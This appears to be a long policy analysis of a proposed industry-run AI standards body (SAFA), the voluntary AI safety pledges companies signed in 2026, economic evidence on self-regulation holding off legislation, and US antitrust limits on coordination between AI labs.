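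Accounts of the reason differ. 李 blames public opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia, while Stan reports that the draft lacked support within the administration. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also objected in a phone call with President Trump in mid-August. According to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), Trump placed the call, and Zuckerberg did not ask him to drop the plan but argued that the people appointed to the body should share Trump's light-touch approach.

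Constantin (2026) reported in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that by early September the White House was choosing between two bodies, both run by the industry. One would have copied FINRA, and the other the Motion Picture Association's voluntary film ratings, under which a studio may release a film without a rating.

The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved, according to 李. The three companies had already begun talking before 12 September, when Dario Amodei publicly asked AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed the talks three days later and traced the idea to Demis Hassabis's July proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic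 and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information revealed the plan for SAFA, which would lack the federal oversight Hassabis had proposed ten weeks earlier.

Because the White House has asked the three companies to agree among themselves first, any one of them can delay the government by failing to agree with the other two. Under the self-regulator that Thomas designed, a public supervisor could set a deadline and write the rule itself if the industry missed it. The White House has not publicly set the three companies a deadline.

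### What SAFA would do

李 gives the fullest account of SAFA's planned work. It would have four tasks:

- It would support outside testing of models before their release.
- It would write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents.
- It would spell out what labs must do to keep the voluntary promises they have already made.
- It would set up a system for qualifying independent auditors and audit firms.

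The third task matters most for future legislation. Labs have promised many times to let outsiders test their models, but "outside testing" could mean six weeks with full access or two days with a chatbot. SAFA could define the term as, for example, two independent teams each working for at least four weeks on a version of the model without safeguards. An auditor could check that, and a legislator could copy it into a bill. But SAFA could also define it as whatever its founders already do, which would let them keep the promise without changing anything.

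The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, already examines leading models if their developers agree, as Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) noted. Some members thought that CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complicated tests and wanted to add more tests. These would be welcome, but an industry-funded tester could make it easier for Congress to leave CAISI small. If SAFA instead paid for computing power and tools for CAISI's staff, the agency would keep the expertise it would need to enforce a law.

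Membership was also undecided. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The planners did not expect Meta and many open-model developers to be in the first round, though they could be included later if their models became capable enough. Nobody has explained how a voluntary body would make Meta submit a model, and the founders have not set out any enforcement powers. Large customers could refuse to buy untested models, but this would have little effect on an open-weight model that anyone can download.

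The group had also discussed candidates for SAFA's senior posts, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, were candidates for scientific adviser. The group had not yet approached some of the candidates.

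Leaders with friends in both parties could help turn SAFA's standards into law, but they could also make SAFA look impressive long before it had done anything. The former participant in the work of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) similarly doubted whether a new organisation would solve the problem.

### Three pledges in ten weeks

While SAFA remained a plan, AI companies signed three new pledges with governments or public figures. The table compares them.

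| Pledge | Signatories | Main promises | Checking and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls on what models can do and how they behave; staff with the power to stop models from hacking; outside evaluation | Outside evaluators and a board-level committee at each company; no announced penalties |
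| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, 9 November 2026 | Ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and six countries | Ways to shut models down; outside testing | No shared limits on risk |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI | Ten principles, including human control, fairness, dignity and protection of the environment | Unclear whether they bind anyone |

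Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies named as signatories of all three. Google did not sign the Paris Call, and Microsoft did not sign the White House commitment, although its chief executive attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. Amazon, which belongs to the FMF, is not a named signatory of any of them. The texts contain different promises, so a company can choose the ones that suit it, and a journalist comparing two companies may find that they never signed the same document.

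The Dumfries House Principles are the vaguest. They came out of a meeting that King Charles hosted in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that organises conferences, drafted them. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the companies promised to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". An inspector could not check a model against that phrase without a long list of definitions. The principles may still have some value as a statement of what the companies think they owe the public, but a legislator would find little in them to copy.

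The Paris Call is more concrete. President Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the meeting, described its priorities as independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacked teeth. The complaint is reasonable because the Call sets no limits on risk. If two signatories found that their models gave novices the same amount of help with a pathogen, one could withhold its model and the other could release it without either breaking its commitments. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 also set their own thresholds, so two and a half years of further pledges had not settled how much risk is acceptable.

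The White House commitment changed most after the signing. Zuckerberg drafted it about six weeks after his phone call with Trump about the proposed regulator. It was a single page with no penalties or timetable (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Trump called it "morally binding". In mid-October, a White House task force on AI adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

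In December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. The companies must have internal safety teams and outside evaluators by 31 December, and internal controls and independent review committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses one.

This gives some support to the view that a weak first step can lead to a stronger one, since a pledge without dates gained them in just over two months. But the deadlines are for setting things up, so a company could appoint a committee in January and then ignore its advice. The dates also come too early for SAFA to help. The labs will choose their outside evaluators by the end of December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). SAFA will probably not have qualified any auditors by then.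 Once a lab has a contract with an evaluator it likes, it will have a reason to oppose any standard that would disqualify that evaluator.

### How a voluntary step can hold off a law

The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett explained in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) why an industry might restrain itself to avoid regulation. In their model, which is about pollution, people who want a law have to organise, raise money and persuade legislators. If companies improve their behaviour first, a law would achieve less, and the campaign may no longer be worth the effort.

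A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a law would require safety work worth 10 to the public, and campaigning for the law costs the public 4. If companies do nothing, the public gains 10 − 4 = 6 by campaigning, so it campaigns. If companies first do voluntary work worth v, the law would add only 10 − v, and campaigning is worthwhile only if that is more than 4. Companies can therefore prevent the campaign by doing work worth 6, and avoid the remaining work worth 4.

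The public is no worse off in this example. It gets 6 without a campaign, the same as it would have had after winning the law and paying for the campaign. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett similarly found conditions under which self-regulation leaves everyone at least as well off, once they counted the cost of trying to influence policy. Preventing a law is therefore not always harmful, and critics of industry bodies need to show that the voluntary work gives the public less than a campaign would have, after its costs.

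The result changes if the campaign might fail. If it succeeds with probability p, it is worthwhile only if p(10 − v) is greater than 4. When p is one half, voluntary work worth 2 is enough to prevent the campaign. When p is 0.4 or lower, the campaign is not worthwhile even if the companies do no voluntary work. An industry therefore has less reason to restrain itself when legislators are unlikely to act.

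The model also assumes that the public can see how much the companies are doing. If the public believes the voluntary work is worth 6 when it is really worth 1, it will give up a campaign that would have left it with 6 and get 1 instead. The industry body will then have harmed the public by making weak practice look better than it is, which is what its critics fear.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested part of their theory on American data on toxic emissions. They measured the threat of regulation by membership of conservation groups and found that a greater threat led companies to cut their emissions. This supports the claim that companies restrain themselves when they fear a law, but it does not establish that their restraint prevented one.

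For *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz ran experiments on three groups that can press for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. They varied what participants learned about companies' voluntary programmes, then compared how much government regulation the participants still wanted. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less keen on stricter rules, especially when every company in the industry had joined.

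The finding about officials and activists is the most worrying, since they follow the subject closely and might be expected to notice that a programme was modest. But the participants were answering survey questions about the environment, and someone who has just read about a voluntary programme may pay it more attention than a busy legislator would. The experiments also suggest that SAFA would do less to reduce demand for a law if Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs stayed out. This is awkward for people who want broader industry bodies, because wider membership would make a body more useful for coordination but also better at holding off legislation.

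Better information may reduce the problem. In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that support for a carbon tax fell when people were also offered a cheap measure that signed households up for green energy unless they opted out. Support did not fall when the researchers disclosed how little the cheap measure would achieve. A government programme is different from an industry body, but the result suggests that an honest description of what SAFA does and doesn't check could prevent much of the damage.

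### Did pledges hold off a federal law in 2026?

Events in Washington look at first like pledges replacing law. Constantin describes a pattern in which binding reviews of AI models become voluntary after companies talk to the White House. In May 2026 Trump postponed an order under which labs would have voluntarily shared models with the government before release. In June he signed a narrower order that told agencies to develop a classified method for measuring models' hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The August draft for a self-regulator stalled, and in September the companies signed a one-page pledge.

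The argument over the May order complicates this story. The order had already been rewritten to rule out compulsory licensing. Tech Policy Press reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser and its former AI czar, still worried that the voluntary reviews might one day become compulsory. Critics of self-regulation predicted the opposite, that such measures would replace law. If voluntary reviews reliably did so, opponents of regulation should have welcomed them.

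Lawfare concluded from the postponement that this administration would accept only voluntary measures and objected to the government having any settled role. If so, the September pledge probably did not prevent a federal law, because Trump already opposed one and Congress was deadlocked. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the pledge as a stopgap for legislation. In the terms of the earlier example, p was already low, so the companies had little need to offer much.

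The pledge could still have made p lower. Zuckerberg got the idea from a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. After the signing, Johnson told reporters that the legislative ideas of an earlier House task force had been "rendered obsolete" by new technology and that consensus was "elusive". He might well have said the same without a pledge, but having one meant he could cite it while Congress did nothing.

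Demand for a law did not visibly fall in the following weeks. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had published new proposals for regulation, and Bill Gates had written to Congress asking for a separate AI regulator to enforce rules on major developers. Democrats will control the new Congress that meets in January 2027, which should make legislation somewhat more likely, though Trump could veto it. If Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett are right, the greater threat of legislation should lead the labs to offer more than they did in September.

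These events do not show how much the pledges mattered. The break-in at Hugging Face and the resignations of safety researchers were also increasing public concern, so demand for a law might have grown faster without the pledges. The people who kept asking for a law were unusually well informed, and the pledges may have had more effect on voters who saw only the photographs from the White House lunch.

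### Voluntary standards that became compulsory

The American electricity grid is a clear older example of voluntary standards that became law. Utilities founded what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, three years after a major blackout in the north-east. NERC wrote standards for keeping the grid stable, but for decades it relied on peer pressure to get companies to follow them. In August 2003 another blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that companies had broken several of NERC's standards.

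Congress made reliability standards compulsory in 2005. NERC submitted 107 of its standards to the federal energy regulator, which approved 83 of them in March 2007, and since that June companies have faced fines for breaking them. The voluntary work clearly helped, because legislators and officials did not have to invent rules for a technology that the engineers understood better than they did. But the change took almost 40 years and a second disaster. NERC's leaders had been asking for compulsory standards since the late 1990s, so even an industry body that wants a law can wait a long time for it.

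FINRA developed much more quickly. In 1936, American securities dealers formed a voluntary association with no legal power to discipline its members. Two years later, Congress allowed such associations to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission and enforce rules under its supervision. The National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, then replaced the voluntary association. Congress had created the commission only in 1934, so the dealers were organising alongside a new regulator that wanted help. SAFA's founders have copied FINRA's structure, but they have no such regulator to work with.

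The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme did not stop legislation either, since laws came to cover most of the activities in its original codes. These cases suggest that self-regulation is unlikely to prevent law permanently, but the delay may matter more. A grid can recover from a blackout in days, but if the equivalent AI accident is an epidemic, a law passed afterwards will come too late for many people.

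### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the best evidence that AI companies' voluntary work can become law. In October 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) encouraged labs to publish their safety policies before a summit. Companies then promised frameworks at Seoul, and by November 2025 at least 12 had one, more than double the number at the start of that year, according to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. When it took effect on 1 January 2026, publishing a safety framework became a legal duty, little more than two years after it had been a new idea.

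The law's strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, sets thresholds and decides on safeguards. It must follow that framework, report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. If it makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The FMF has never publicly required its members to publish and explain changes in this way, although they could easily do so.

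SB 53 therefore supports the view that voluntary practice can prepare the way for law. But an industry body deserves only part of the credit, because the first frameworks came before the FMF's guidance and a government deadline prompted several of the later ones.

SB 53 also suggests that voluntary practice can limit what legislators ask for. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire independent auditors. Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 stayed much closer to what leading labs already did, and legislators removed an audit requirement from an earlier draft. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it would make existing practices compulsory and stop labs from abandoning them when competition increased.

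That is a real benefit, but each company still chooses its own thresholds, just as it did under the Seoul pledge. A developer that sets a high threshold for danger can obey the law by keeping to that threshold. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what two years of FMF membership seems to cost. That would not much deter a lab that expected to gain hundreds of millions of dollars from an early launch, although its managers might care about the bad publicity.

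Making voluntary promises enforceable can lead companies to weaken them. If a company can be fined for breaking its framework, its lawyers have a reason to replace "we will pause" with "we will consider pausing". Anthropic weakened its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, though nothing public suggests that the law caused the change. Every developer still has this incentive, and a legislature can remove it only by writing some of the framework's content into the law.

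### The European code of practice

The European Union, by contrast, legislated first. Its AI Act of 2024 placed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice then explained one way to fulfil them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, the code's safety and security chapter went through several rounds of drafting, with comments from AI companies, civil society and independent experts. The European Commission published the final version in July 2025.

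Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that stays out has to show the Commission that it meets its obligations in some other way. This solves much of the problem with voluntary bodies, because a company cannot escape its legal duties by leaving the code.

The code took a lot from the labs' own frameworks. A signatory must sort risks into tiers, decide in advance which risks are acceptable, and describe the safeguards it will use. But the code goes further than most frameworks did, because it generally requires independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models and makes signatories justify their choices to the EU's AI Office. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. If that turnover is €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600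 million, hundreds of times the maximum for one violation in California.

The public may learn less under the European system, because companies send their full frameworks to the AI Office and only have to publish a summary, and only in some circumstances. In California, outsiders can read and criticise a company's framework, but no public body examines whether its thresholds are sensible. A lab that has to comply with both systems gets some scrutiny from outsiders and some from a public body.

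Companies seem to have responded to these laws. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The timing does not prove that the laws were the reason, but they probably had an effect that FMF membership alone did not, because xAI has never been a member and Meta had been one for more than a year before the deadlines came close.

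A fuller document may still be poor. METR (2025) published a template framework that companies can adapt, with headings that use the European code's vocabulary. METR warned that it did not believe the template was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. A company could use it to produce the paperwork the law asks for while its testing remained weak. Legislators who copy a voluntary practice will also copy its faults unless they add to it.

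### Australia's second thoughts

Australia wrote its voluntary rules with a law in mind. In September 2024 its government published a voluntary AI safety standard with ten "guardrails", and on the same day it proposed ten compulsory ones for high-risk uses of AI. The first nine in each set were nearly identical. Companies that followed the voluntary standard would therefore have had little more to do to comply with the law.

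In December 2025 the Australian government set the compulsory guardrails aside and said that it would rely mainly on existing laws, but by December 2026 it had announced AI legislation. The leading labs had by then signed pledges in Washington, Seoul and elsewhere, but these did not persuade the government that a law was unnecessary. An announcement is weaker evidence than a statute, especially from a government that has already changed its mind once. Still, the case suggests that a government can use a voluntary standard to prepare for a compulsory one, provided that it writes the standard itself and states from the start what it may later require.

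### How SAFA's standards could enter the law

SAFA could affect how the law is applied even if Congress never mentions it. California's SB 53 requires a developer's framework to explain how it takes account of national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", and a lab could cite SAFA's standards there. A lab that ignored strict standards would have to explain itself to the public and the state. But if the standards were weak, every large developer could cite them, and a California official would have trouble arguing that the industry's agreed practice was unreasonable.

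The bigger danger is a law that treats membership of a voluntary scheme as proof of compliance. OpenAI asked for something close to this in August 2025, when it urged Newsom to treat developers as meeting California's requirements if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Its concern about duplicate rules was reasonable, and the European code is backed by a statute. But an agreement with CAISI is voluntary, and SAFA would be under even less public control. If Congress overrode state laws and accepted SAFA membership instead, it would replace a weak but enforceable duty with one the companies could rewrite themselves.

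Legislators could use SAFA's technical work without giving SAFA that power. They could require a particular test that SAFA developed, set the passing score themselves, and let a public agency update both. NERC's regulator did something similar when it approved 83 of the 107 standards and held back the rest. SAFA's engineers would still save the government years of work, and its members would lose only the right to decide how much of that work applied to them.

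## Competition law and the companies left out

The labs planning SAFA compete for the same customers, and American competition law (antitrust law) limits what competitors may agree on. Agreeing to share warnings carries fairly little legal risk, but agreeing to hold back a product carries much more, even though it may do more for safety. The same law protects companies outside an industry body, because its members could otherwise write a safety standard that those companies can't meet.

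### What rivals may not agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds outright, or "per se", whatever the companies' motives. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that a court could treat a joint promise to delay models as a restriction of output.

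Section 1 applies only if the companies have agreed on something. OpenAI doesn't violate it by holding back a model that failed OpenAI's own tests, and Anthropic can respond by deciding independently to test for longer. The companies could violate Section 1 if each waits because the other has promised to.

Safety is a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price, on the ground that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (quoted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI labs, partly because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought anything from them. But a collapsing bridge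 also kills people who never hired an engineer, so the labs would need a better reason to be treated differently.

Besides government agencies, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue, and a private plaintiff who wins can usually collect three times the loss. On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow down, and the heads of three rivals publicly agreed. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). They argue that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, but accept that each company may slow down on its own.

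The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, rather than merely expressing similar opinions on the same day. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that both statements are now in the lawsuit. Even a doubtful case can worry a company's lawyers. If ten million subscribers each lost $1 a month for a year, the damages would be $120 million, which would then be tripled to $360 million.

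### A standards body that shut out a competitor

Courts usually apply the rule of reason to joint standard-setting, since a common standard can make products safer and easier to compare. But a standard can also let companies decide whether a competitor may sell its product. The Supreme Court addressed this danger in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988).

Allied Tube was the largest American maker of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires inside buildings. Indian Head made a plastic version and wanted the National Electrical Code to approve it. A private association wrote the code, but many state and local governments copied it into law, so conduit it did not approve was very hard to sell. An expert panel approved the plastic conduit, and only a majority at the association's 1980 annual meeting could overturn the decision.

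The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the plastic conduit. They paid more than $100,000 for membership and travel, and group leaders used walkie-talkies to tell the recruits when to vote. Few of the recruits had the technical documents they needed to follow the discussion. The meeting rejected the plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390.

A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, before tripling, although it found that Allied Tube had broken none of the association's rules. The Supreme Court refused to treat the campaign as protected lobbying. It objected to letting companies with an economic interest decide a private standard without any protection against bias. There was some scientific basis for fearing that plastic conduit could give off toxic fumes in a fire, which made it harder for outsiders to tell whether the campaign was a precaution or an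 attack on a rival.

The association itself can also be liable. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers responsible after volunteers on one of its committees used its name to suggest that a boiler part was unsafe. One of the volunteers worked for a manufacturer that competed with the part's maker.

SAFA could face a similar problem. Suppose its founders required every developer to be able to cut off a dangerous user within an hour, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do. The rule would have a real safety purpose, but it would also remove some of the founders' competitors from the list of approved models. SB 53's reference to industry-consensus practices could also give the rule legal force.

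### How risky each kind of cooperation is

Warning other companies about a vulnerability, such as a jailbreak, carries the least legal risk because it reveals little about the sender's business. The risk grows if the warning also includes a release date or a planned price. The FMF already restricts what members may do with a warning, which should help if anyone challenges the arrangement.

Agreeing on a test also carries fairly little legal risk. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's public models, and both remained free to decide what to do about the results. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most cooperation of this kind under the rule of reason. The legal risk is greater if a test's designers choose it to make a competitor fail, or if customers won't buy a model that hasn't passed.

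An agreement not to release a model that fails the test is much riskier, because the developers have promised to withhold products. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has investigated the danger and added safeguards. In one version, the developers sign a contract with each other, and a court might condemn that contract per se.

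In another version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause. Felstead considers this easier to defend, particularly if the auditor uses objective tests, but one lab's failure would still stop another lab's work. A body could reduce the legal risk further by withholding its certificate from the failed model but leaving the developer free to sell it, though this would also weaken the protection.

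An agreement to slow development in general carries the most legal risk. The labs could not point to a specific model that had failed a test, and customers might wait longer for every improvement. Yet the two-lab example seemed to require this kind of agreement. A plaintiff's lawyer could use its monitoring and penalties as evidence that the labs had made an agreement and meant to enforce it.

Competition law may therefore explain part of the FMF's reluctance to set thresholds or punish members. It explains much less of the FMF's silence about what members do, since the FMF could publish a log of changes to their frameworks, or require outside audits, without dictating when they release models.

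### Guidance and exemptions

In a 2024 submission to the Commerce Department, Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on "permissible AI industry safety coordination". But that December, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors. Those guidelines presumed that some cooperation was lawful, for instance if the companies had no more than 20% of the market between them. The leading AI labs would probably have been too large to benefit.

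The FTC and DOJ announced in February 2026 that they planned to issue new guidelines on collaboration between competitors (Perlman, *FTC, DOJ Mulling New Competitor Collaboration Guidelines*, 2026). The FTC's questions for the public covered new technologies and information sharing. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked for guidance specifically on AI safety and security. The venture capital firm a16z argued in its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026) that legal uncertainty hurts start-ups most, because large companies can afford to have lawyers review every collaboration. It wanted any protection to depend partly on the companies' market power. The American Antitrust Institute opposed any such protected categories.

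Senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

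The main legal options differ in how much cooperation they would protect.

| Option | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge their plan | It can change its mind, and private plaintiffs can still sue |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Guarantees the rule of reason for joint research and standards bodies, and can limit damages to the actual loss | Does not cover agreements to restrict the supply of products |
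| Exemption for sharing information about risks | Protects companies that exchange information or help each other to reduce the risks of frontier models | Congress would have to pass it, and it might not cover pauses |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Gives companies a defence for actions under an agreement that the government has approved | Depends on the president |
| Law requiring a pause when a model crosses a danger threshold | Makes an agreement between the labs unnecessary | Congress would have to pass it and define the threshold |

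The research act protects a standards body only if the body's procedures are open, balance different interests, and include due process and appeals. A SAFA that three labs controlled might not qualify. This protection for standards bodies also doesn't cover the companies taking part in them, so Google could still be liable for misusing SAFA even if SAFA qualified.

The exemption for sharing information would be modelled on a 2015 law that lets companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a version for AI that would still let the government ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Such an exemption seems well suited to the FMF's existing work.

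The Defense Production Act offers a way to act without a new law. Under section 708, the president can have an official work out a voluntary agreement with companies to help provide for the national defence. The attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose. Companies that follow the approved agreement have a legal defence if someone sues them, unless they acted to break antitrust law. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

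Thomas wants to use the act to start a self-regulator before Congress creates a permanent one. An agreement on testing whether AI models can help with biological weapons would fit the act's purpose fairly well. An agreement to slow all AI research would be harder to justify as a contribution to national defence, especially to a president who thinks slowing down helps China. The procedure would at least give a public official a role in the labs' discussions, which SAFA's founders have not planned.

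Most of the antitrust experts who contributed in November to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have often set "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another feared that if safety could excuse a loss of competition, companies would soon ask for other social goals to count too.

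Guidance would probably be enough for sharing warnings and designing tests, which are unlikely to be illegal anyway. It would do much less for a coordinated slowdown, because it can't stop subscribers from suing. A law requiring a pause would be better than an exemption allowing one, because an exemption would let the labs choose when to stop and whom to include. Those choices give them the most to gain at their rivals' expense.

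### The incumbents' club

Some people distrust a strict body more than a weak one because the companies that are ahead today could write rules that keep them there. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compared writing such rules to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that makers of generic drugs could never enter the market.

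Amodei has replied that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Legislators can aim rules at frontier companies, as California did when it exempted smaller companies from SB 53's strictest duties. But a rule that slows all frontier companies may still help the leader, because its rivals have less chance to catch up.

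Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI took objections to President Trump before the plan for a supervised self-regulator stalled. According to *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal, they feared that the body would concentrate influence in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also questioned who would sit on it and how it would work, and preferred to keep the existing rules. Zuckerberg also argued that AI companies already have enough responsibility and incentive to build safe technology, and opposed making them all slow down together.

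Their worry about concentration deserves an answer whatever their motives, which are fairly clear. Nvidia sells chips to developers of every kind, including many that stricter rules might hold back, and Meta would have had to accept rules that its rivals helped write. Zuckerberg's claim about incentives is weaker because it leaves out the pressure to rush in the two-lab example. Musk's position is hard to reconcile with his earlier public support for Amodei's call for a slowdown.

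Their success may have made the concentration worse. The three labs that Huang worried about are now planning SAFA without public supervision, so a company that dislikes one of its standards might have to bring an antitrust case, as Indian Head did.

Because SAFA may not cover many developers of open-weight models until later, some people in the industry worry that it will become a barrier to entry and keep those developers from helping to set the standards, according to 李. By the time their models qualify, the founders could have spent two years writing rules based on their own products. The disagreement was already visible in July, before SAFA had been named, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign the letter defending open-weight AI (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*).

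Thomas's plan would not give these companies much more of a voice. Companies that deploy open-weight models would follow the public supervisor's rules but would not take part in the self-regulator. A public registry would list the open-weight models that had passed its tests, and taxpayers would pay for the testing. Each company that deployed a listed model would have to attest that it had not weakened the safeguards. This arrangement would protect open developers from rules written by their direct competitors, though the supervisor would still rely on those competitors for much of its expertise.

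### Letting more companies in without lowering the standard

An industry body with low requirements can admit more labs, but it may make careless ones look responsible. High requirements may exclude companies that the body's founders would like to see fail. The body can ease this trade-off by treating the cost of proving safety separately from the difficulty of achieving it. For example, a small lab may have a safe model but be unable to afford a $2 million audit. Helping it pay would widen membership without lowering the safety standard.

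Fees are the easiest part to change. The FMF appears to charge a flat fee of $500,000, which is 0.005% of the budget of a lab that spends $10 billion but 2.5% for a lab that spends $20 million. If each company instead paid 0.01% of its budget, the large lab would pay $1 million and the small lab $2,000. The large labs' fees could also pay for small labs' audits. But companies that pay more should not get more votes, because the largest could then buy more control over the rules.

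Open standards would help companies that can't or don't want to join. A body could publish its requirements, let any developer use them without charge, and certify non-members on the same terms as members. An independent tester would have to keep its test questions secret, as under Hassabis's plan, but the body could still publish the method and the passing score so that outsiders could check whether the score was reasonable.

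The wording of a standard matters as much as access to it. A rule that developers must be able to close users' accounts excludes open-weight models. A standard could instead require that a skilled team with a fixed budget be unable to get dangerous help from the model, which would apply to both open and closed models. For an open-weight model, the team would also have to try removing the safeguards by retraining it, since real attackers can do so. Open-weight models might fail more often, but the body would be excluding them on evidence of danger rather than because it preferred one way of doing business.

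Independent people should decide which companies can join and which models pass. This isn't enough if members can overrule them. In *Allied Tube*, an expert panel had approved the plastic conduit before the steel companies packed the meeting and overruled the panel. The decisions would have to be final, or any appeal would have to go to someone else without a stake in the outcome. Independent decision-makers also can't do much about biased criteria, so companies outside the body need a chance to comment on the criteria before the body adopts them.

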